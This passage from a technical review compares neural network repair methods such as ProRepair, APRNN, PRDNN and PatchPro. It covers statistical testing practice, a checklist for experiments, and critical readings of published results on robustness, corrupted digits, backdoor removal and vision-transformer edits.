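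If the claim is about proofs, undecided specifications count as not fixed. If many specifications are undecided, the researcher should check whether the conclusion still holds when some of them count as fixed. Comparing several methods also requires a correction, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If A versus B had the smallest p-value of three comparisons, at 0.04, Holm's method would multiply it by three, giving 0.12.

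### Why one network is not enough

McNemar's test assumes that the 100 results are independent, but each method's results all come from a single edit. In a last-layer repair, every specification for the digit 7 depends on the same row of weights. If A happens to find a good row, it may fix a group of 7s that B misses. Fixing one specification can also make another harder to fix.

Suppose the 20 specifications on which A and B differ form four groups of five, and the specifications in each group always succeed or fail together. Then there are only four independent results, three favouring A and one favouring B. The exact test on these four gives p = 0.625 instead of 0.041, which leaves almost no evidence for A.

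Testing on balls around new, randomly drawn images avoids part of the problem. Once both edits are final, one new ball's result doesn't affect another's, so McNemar's test can validly compare those two edited networks. It still can't show that A would do better on another network, with another repair set or with another random seed. The seed alone can make a large difference. In a study by You et al., Arachne corrected an average of 12.7% of a digit classifier's errors over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points.

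To draw conclusions about repair methods, a researcher should treat the starting network as the unit of comparison. For each network, they draw several repair sets, run both methods on each set with several seeds, and average the results into one difference between the methods. Deterministic methods don't need repeated seeds, but they still need several repair sets.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can then compare the methods across networks. It ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the rank sums of the positive and negative ones. If A's lead on eight networks is 10, 4, 7, −3, 12, 5, 1 and 8 points, the exact two-sided test gives p = 0.023. With five networks, p cannot fall below 0.0625 even if A wins on all of them, so a test at the 5% level needs at least six. Training one architecture from several seeds supports a claim about that architecture and dataset, but a broader claim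 needs other architectures and datasets too.

### Checklist

Before the runs:

- Save each starting network once and check that converted copies give the same logits.
- Give every method the same balls, labels and radii, and the same attack as a source of counterexamples.
- Set one pool of clean data, and keep the validation, generalisation and test sets separate from it.
- Set limits on time, memory and hardware cost, and include tuning in the time limit.
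- Give each method the same number of tuning trials, and reproduce a published result to check that it works.
- Choose the final verifier, the main measures and the statistical test.

During the runs:

- Compare the methods on the same fixed layers, then let each method choose its own.
- Include the unedited network, last-layer fine-tuning and random edits of equal size.
- Run each method at several values of the setting that trades efficacy against accuracy.
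- Use at least six starting networks, with several repair sets and seeds for each.
- Record every crash, timeout, memory failure and infeasible program.

In the write-up:

- Plot efficacy against drawdown for every setting, and compare drawdown at equal efficacy.
- Report efficacy over all attempts, and drawdown over the repairs that both methods completed.
- Give the number of failures by cause, and list false reports of success separately.
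- State which layers each method edited, how many weights it changed and how much clean data it used.
- Give the difference between methods for each network, with a confidence interval and a p-value corrected for the number of comparisons.
- Publish the edited networks, specifications and scripts so that others can repeat the final check.

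## What the published comparisons found

Most comparisons between repair methods use finite lists of inputs. The evidence on whole regions comes from the SpecRepair and PREPARED experiments described earlier and from the two studies that introduced ProRepair and PatchPro. In all but one of the studies below, the researchers tested their own method against others.

### Boxes with a few free pixels

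Ma and colleagues compared ProRepair with APRNN by repairing one region at a time, using the tasks described earlier, in which only the first few non-zero pixels of an image may vary. They ran 20 trials for each number of pixels. With fewer than ten free pixels on MNIST, both methods had small drawdowns, at worst 1.28 points for APRNN and 0.41 for ProRepair. With 16 free pixels, APRNN's worst drawdown was 20.13 points and it took over 12,000 seconds on average. One of its 20 programs had no solution and another ran out of memory. ProRepair took less than a second and preserved the network's accuracy.

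APRNN did worse on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, where it lost about eight or nine points of accuracy with only eight or nine free values and failed on larger regions. ProRepair lost 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on the traffic signs, and no repair took more than about three seconds. When one edit had to repair several regions, APRNN could handle at most five free values on CIFAR-10 and 11 on MNIST, while ProRepair's loss of accuracy remained negligible.

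Both tools finish with a proof, so these are region-wise repairs, and the difference in time is too large for hardware or tuning to explain. But ProRepair was compared only with APRNN, which has to list every corner of the region. PREPARED, published a year earlier, had already replaced corners with bounds, and Ma and colleagues did not test it. Their experiment shows the advantage of bounds over corners, but not whether ProRepair's other main choice, editing the feature extractor, also helped.

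APRNN's loss of accuracy is harder to explain than its running time. In Tao and colleagues' own test on a similar digit network, with the same radius and 16 free pixels, APRNN's drawdown stayed below one point. The 20.13-point drawdown is the worst of 20 trials, so a typical trial may have been much closer to Tao and colleagues' result. The two studies may also have edited different layers or used images of different difficulty.

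The gap on the aircraft networks may also depend on the set-up. Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair and APRNN on 36 networks that violated one safety property. ProRepair repaired all of them and APRNN repaired eight. Before running APRNN, they divided the input space into more than 500 pieces, whereas Tao and colleagues had used 27,600 in their successful repair of one network. A finer division might have let APRNN repair more of the networks.

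Ma and colleagues had no public test data for these networks and did not report how the repairs changed the rest of their behaviour. Chi and colleagues repaired violations of the same property on 35 of the networks and compared each edited network's answers with the original's on 5,000 test inputs. PatchPro changed none of the answers, CARE changed 13%, REASSURE 85% and PRDNN 89%. Counting only the corrected counterexamples would have missed this damage, because PRDNN and REASSURE corrected every one listed.

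### Balls around whole images

In their main experiment, Chi and colleagues tested local robustness when every pixel may vary. They repaired between 50 and 1,000 adversarial inputs at a time, with a limit of 10,000 seconds, on three MNIST networks and several larger ones. They compared their method with CARE, PRDNN, APRNN, REASSURE, TRADES and ART, which trains the whole network on a verifier's bounds. After each repair, they ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on the edited network.

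The table gives the results for 100 adversarial inputs on the convolutional digit network at ε = 0.1 and on VGG19, a CIFAR-10 classifier, at ε = 4/255. The last column gives results for balls around test images not used in the repair.

| Network | Method | Listed inputs corrected | Drawdown (points) | Repaired balls that survived attack | Other balls that survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
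| MNIST, convolutional | CARE | 0% | 1.3 | 1% | 8.2% |
| | PRDNN | 100% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| | APRNN | 100% | 0.1 | 0% | 8.6% |
| | REASSURE | 100% | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| | TRADES | 94% | 0.7 | 57% | 48.5% |
| | ART | 10% | 88.7 | 11% | 9.6% |
| | PatchPro | 100% | 0.0 | 100% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | CARE | 5% | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| | PRDNN | 100% | 24.8 | 0% | 0% |
| | APRNN | 100% | 20.0 | 0% | 0% |
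| | TRADES | 95% | 11.9 | 0% | 3.7% |
| | PatchPro | 100% | 0.0 | 100% | 93.4% |

PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE corrected every listed input, but the attack still found a counterexample in every ball they were meant to repair. The results for PRDNN and APRNN come from the best layer for each, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain their failures. However, these tools received one fixed list of inputs, and they might do better in a verification loop.

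PatchPro scores 100% on the repaired balls, but the look-up program described earlier would also score 100%, with no drawdown. Both identify each repaired ball by its distance from a stored image. On MNIST, a verifier proves the patched balls robust. On CIFAR-10, PatchPro trains its patches on sampled features, so the 100% means only that AutoAttack found no counterexample.

The figures for unrepaired balls are much less convincing. PatchPro's 93.4% on VGG19 equals that network's clean accuracy, and it stays the same at both radii and for every number of repaired inputs. On ResNet18, the other CIFAR-10 network, the figure is always 88.3%, again the clean accuracy. This is probably because PatchPro chooses the patches for an unrepaired ball using the original network's label for the clean image at the centre, then keeps those patches for the whole ball. In real use, an attacked image arrives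 without its clean original, so PatchPro wouldn't have that label. The 93.4% is therefore weak evidence of how the network would resist a real attack.

TRADES was the only rival method that made many other balls robust, and it did so only on the digit networks. Neither Chi and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning in a verification loop on whole balls, so their results don't show whether a specialised region-wise method is worth its extra complexity.

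### Corrupted digits

Ma and colleagues' other image experiments are point-wise, because they repaired networks on lists of images and checked only the labels. In one experiment, each repair used 100 digits with one of 15 types of corruption. The table shows averages over the 15 repairs of a network with six hidden layers. The gain is the rise in accuracy on new images with the same corruption.

| Method | Drawdown (points) | Gain (points) | Time |
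|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 0.7 | 12.8 | 1.6 s |
| PRDNN | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 s |
| APRNN | 2.9 | 5.0 | 100 s |
| REASSURE | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1,921 s |

The averages don't show that PRDNN and APRNN each lowered accuracy on new images for eight of the 15 corruption types, while ProRepair raised it for all 15. Most of those eight were mild corruptions, on which the original network already scored over 80%, so there was little to gain and an edit computed from 100 errors could easily lower accuracy. On fog, ProRepair gained 58.7 points, APRNN 33.0 and PRDNN 6.8.

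Over this network and two deeper ones, the average drawdown was 1.8 points for ProRepair, 9.0 for APRNN and 10.4 for PRDNN. If that average weights each network equally, APRNN must have lost an average of about 12 points on the two deeper networks. Tao and colleagues measured losses of only 2.7 and 1.4 points on networks of those sizes, but they repaired only for fog. APRNN also found no solution in some cases, such as rescaled digits on the largest network.

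All four methods received the same 100 images, so ProRepair had no advantage in data. But none received clean images to preserve. Preservation constraints greatly reduced the damage in *WARP*, so this comparison tested PRDNN and APRNN without a protection that a user might be able to give them.

### Backdoors

In the backdoor experiments, Ma and colleagues repaired 50 triggered images at a time, using two types of network, four datasets and three kinds of trigger. I-REPAIR and SEAM also received the extra clean images mentioned earlier. The table averages the paper's results over these 24 combinations, excluding failed runs. The VGG column uses VGG16 for CIFAR-100 and VGG11 for the other datasets.

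| Method | Completed runs | Listed inputs corrected | Drawdown, ResNet18 | Drawdown, VGG | Accuracy on new triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 24 | 100% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 73% |
| PRDNN | 21 | 100% | 14.3 | 63.2 | 18% |
| APRNN | 22 | 100% | 12.2 | 62.8 | 16% |
| SEAM | 24 | 76% | 38.3 | 27.2 | 35% |
| I-REPAIR | 24 | 35% | 6.1 | 7.9 | 20% |

The original networks scored about 6% on new triggered images, and ProRepair's repairs generalized to these images far better than the other methods' repairs did. ProRepair took about two seconds at most, whereas PRDNN and APRNN often took many minutes or hours. PRDNN ran out of memory on three CIFAR-100 tasks, and APRNN found no solution in two cases. Such failures became more common as the list of images grew from 10 to 100.

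Memory also limited how many weights the linear programs could edit. Ma and colleagues let PRDNN and APRNN change only 400 rows of one weight matrix in the VGG networks and 200 in ResNet18. Each weight could change by up to 10. These settings follow APRNN's, but a program that can edit few weights may have to change them a lot, which could explain some of the 63-point losses on the VGG networks.

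The losses also depended on the task. With a trigger that shifts every class to the next one, APRNN's repair of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 lost less than 0.1 points, and ProRepair's lost 1.5. ProRepair still generalised much better, scoring 87% on new triggered images, compared with 16% for APRNN. With a nearly invisible trigger on the traffic signs, APRNN lost 66 points and ProRepair lost 5.

ProRepair won despite the disadvantage of not having the extra clean images. More clean data generally helped SEAM, but even 5% of the training set did not help I-REPAIR with a trigger that covers the whole image. The researchers also changed SEAM to unlearn the 50 listed images first, expecting this to work better than its original procedure.

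Backdoor repairs generalise more easily than most. Every triggered image contains the same planted pattern, so an edit that stops the network from responding to that pattern corrects them all. Counterexamples in different ε-balls usually have no shared cause, so ProRepair's score of 73% on new triggered images is weak evidence of how many new ε-balls it would make robust.

### Sixteen methods in one set-up

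You and colleagues (2026) compared 16 published methods, none of them their own, on five image classifiers, from an eight-layer digit network to a 249-layer ImageNet network, with three runs of each. They used half of the original test images as the repair set and the other half for testing. The methods had to correct ordinary misclassifications, so the study contains no ε-ball repairs.

The researchers grouped the methods by how much of the network they edit. Model-level methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, layer-level methods change or patch chosen layers, and neuron-level methods change a few selected neurons or weights.

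| Level | Methods | Errors corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Test inputs newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 | 14.8% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 2 | 6.0% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 8 | 7.3% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

Model-level methods corrected the most errors and were the only group to raise accuracy on average, but they also introduced the most new errors. Side effects were common at every level. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those used model-level methods.

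The averages make the most aggressive methods look better than they are. If a repair lowered accuracy by more than 10%, You and colleagues marked the combination as "corrupted" and reported no scores for it. Editable Training, a retraining method with one of the highest repair rates, was marked corrupted on three of the five datasets, so its scores come from only the other two. Including the failures would lower the model-level average for accuracy.

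The layer-level row is based on only two methods, REASSURE and 3M-DNN. REASSURE could not run on three of the datasets, and 3M-DNN ran out of memory on ImageNet. The researchers left out PRDNN and APRNN, among other methods, so the low rank of layer-level editing is not evidence of how last-layer linear programs would perform.

Results were also worse on larger networks. Apricot, another retraining method, corrected over 70% of the errors on MNIST but only 2.6% on a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey images, and on ImageNet it was corrupted. Arachne's repair rate fell from 12.7% on MNIST to 0.3% on ImageNet.

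The robustness results are the most relevant to ε-balls. You et al. attacked each network before and after repair, with a radius of 0.15 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Apricot reduced the attack's success on MNIST by 70% in relative terms, to 23% of test images, and Editable Training reduced it by 80%, to 16%. Apricot achieved a similar reduction on CIFAR-10, where the best neuron-level method, I-REPAIR, achieved a reduction of 22%. These gains are side effects of correcting ordinary errors, and none comes with a proof.

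The study's text reports that the average rate of newly broken inputs was 0.48% for Arachne, 0.06% for VeRe and 4.05% for I-REPAIR, but the Arachne figures in its results table average 0.61%. These averages are not directly comparable because VeRe ran only on CIFAR-10. The table below compares the three methods on that dataset, with approximate counts for its 5,000 test images.

| Method | Errors corrected | Test inputs newly broken | Images corrected | Images broken |
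|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeRe | 0.5% | 0.06% | 4 | 3 |
| Arachne | 5.4% | 0.75% | 37 | 38 |
| I-REPAIR | 19.6% | 7.36% | 135 | 368 |

VeRe made few correct answers wrong, largely because it changed few answers. I-REPAIR corrected the most errors, but for each image it corrected, it caused nearly three others to be misclassified. None of the three methods raised accuracy more than slightly.

### Test data in earlier work

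You and colleagues also report that some earlier studies misused test data, and they cite the papers on two fine-tuning methods, FSGMix and DeepRepair, as examples. They found that some studies had computed the repair from validation images or part of the test set, and others had used the test set where they should have used a validation set. Either practice can make a repair look more effective than it would be on new images.

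They did not measure how much this had inflated the earlier results. With separate data, FSGMix still raised accuracy on all five datasets, but never by more than 0.23% in relative terms. This suggests that the method has a small but real effect.

Choosing among finished repairs by their test results is a milder form of the same problem. Chi et al. and Ma et al. may have done this when they picked the best layer for PRDNN and APRNN. If so, the choice favoured those two tools, so it cannot explain why ProRepair or PatchPro outperformed them.

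### Three approaches on one transformer block

Ishimoto and colleagues compared search, constraint solving and fine-tuning on the same weights. They edited the two feed-forward layers in the last block of a vision transformer, which have 4.7 million weights in total. Each of their 18 tasks targeted one kind of error on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, such as images that the network wrongly assigned to a particular class. The repair sets contained 14 to 56 misclassified images, and the test sets contained 8 to 42 errors of the same kind.

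The search tool REPTRAN had a higher repair rate than Arachne on every task, but the rate varied from 14.4% to 95.2%. Its break rate reached 5.7% on one task. REPTRAN was also faster on all 18 tasks, averaging 476 seconds against Arachne's 621, although it edited far more weights. Its search usually stopped early because it had found a good solution. Most of REPTRAN's lead in repair rate disappeared when Arachne could edit as many weights.

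The comparison with PRoViT is more informative about families of methods. The table gives each PRoViT variant's average change from REPTRAN's result. The row for the linear program covers only the 13 tasks that the program finished within its 1,800-second limit.

| PRoViT variant | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Fine-tuning | +10% | +20% | −84% |
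| Fine-tuning, then linear program | +5% | −20% | +51% |

Ishimoto and colleagues conclude that no variant beat REPTRAN on all three measures. For fine-tuning, that conclusion depends on averaging across tasks. Fine-tuning's break rate was lower than REPTRAN's on 10 of the 18 tasks, and the median difference was about −5%. Two tasks, on which its break rate was 145% and 218% higher, pull the average difference up to +20%. Fine-tuning had the higher repair rate on 15 tasks and was at least 97% faster on 17. It both repaired more and broke less on eight tasks, while REPTRAN did both on none.

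The researchers attribute fine-tuning's speed to overfitting the small repair sets. However, the repair rates were measured on test images not used in the repair, and a method that had only memorised its repair set would not usually correct more of those images than the search did. On this evidence, plain fine-tuning of one block was at least as good as the search for most of the tasks.

The tests were small, so individual results are uncertain. With eight test errors, one extra correction raises the repair rate by 12.5 percentage points. All the tasks used the same type of transformer, and none involved ε-balls.

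### How the set-ups differ

The table compares the conditions behind these results.

| Study and task | Layers edited | Data given | Final check | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: boxes with a few free pixels | Feature extractor for ProRepair; best late layer for APRNN | The specified regions, with no clean images | Proof by each tool | Counted for each number of pixels |
| Ma and colleagues: corruption and backdoors | As above; I-REPAIR and SEAM follow their own rules | 100 or 50 images; 1% of the training set as well for I-REPAIR and SEAM | Labels of listed and new images | Marked as failed, with no scores |
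| Chi and colleagues: whole-image balls | Best layer for PRDNN and APRNN; added patches for PatchPro | 50 to 1,000 adversarial inputs | Stored inputs, then AutoAttack; also a proof for PatchPro on MNIST | No scores for timeouts; some APRNN runs scored 0% |
| You and colleagues: ordinary errors | Chosen by each method | Repair sets of about 2,000 to 25,000 images; training data for some methods | Labels of test images | No scores, even for runs that finished but lost over 10% accuracy |
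| Ishimoto and colleagues: one kind of error | Same transformer block for all | 14 to 56 misclassified images, plus correctly classified ones | Labels of test images | Timeouts left out of averages |

Chi and colleagues' results for APRNN are hard to interpret. On the small digit network, ten of APRNN's 15 repairs corrected none of the listed inputs. APRNN should return either a network that corrects all of them or no network, yet Chi and colleagues report drawdowns of 48.5 to 83.9 points for these ten repairs. It is unclear which networks were measured, so the figures are a poor basis for comparing APRNN's damage with that of other tools.

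### Why the rankings disagree

CARE's results differ most between studies. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* reports that CARE cut the attack's success by 90% and 96% in adversarial tests, and that the paper's own tool, SHARPEN, was only 5.78% ahead of CARE on a combined score. In Chi and colleagues' tests, CARE corrected at most 18% of the listed inputs on any MNIST or CIFAR-10 network, and none on the convolutional digit network.

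SHARPEN's tests counted only attacks that produced one target label, whereas Chi and colleagues required the correct label for success. Chi and colleagues also used projected gradient descent, a stronger attack than the single-step one in SHARPEN's tests. Either difference could lower CARE's score, but the first probably matters more because it changes what counts as a repair.

Whether PRDNN or APRNN has the lower drawdown varies even within one study. On Chi and colleagues' large fully connected digit network, PRDNN had the lower drawdown in 14 of 15 repairs. With 1,000 inputs at ε = 0.05, it lost 1.9 points and APRNN lost 28.0. On their convolutional network, APRNN had the lower drawdown in all 15. The data, radii and time limit were the same, so the reversal must come from the architecture or the layer that suited it. Tao and colleagues found APRNN less damaging on all three of their networks,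 but these were all fully connected and the inputs were foggy digits. None of these studies supports a general ranking of the two tools.

I-REPAIR was among the best neuron-level methods at correcting errors in the study by You and colleagues, but it corrected only 35% of the listed inputs in Ma and colleagues' backdoor tests. The amount of data may explain much of this difference. You and colleagues gave it 5,000 repair images on CIFAR-10, of which the network probably misclassified about 700. Ma and colleagues gave it 50 triggered images and, for CIFAR-10, 500 clean ones. The type of trigger also mattered. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, I-REPAIR corrected 78% of the listed images when the trigger was a small white square, but none when it covered the whole image.

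Differences in data could also explain the conflicting results for training the whole network. Model-level methods ranked highest in You and colleagues' comparison, where they had thousands of repair images and, for some methods, the original training set. In Chi and colleagues' tests, TRADES had only the adversarial samples, and its drawdown on VGG19 at 4/255 fell from 18.6 points with 50 samples to 6.1 with 1,000. How retraining compares with a targeted edit therefore depends partly on how many images the researchers supply.
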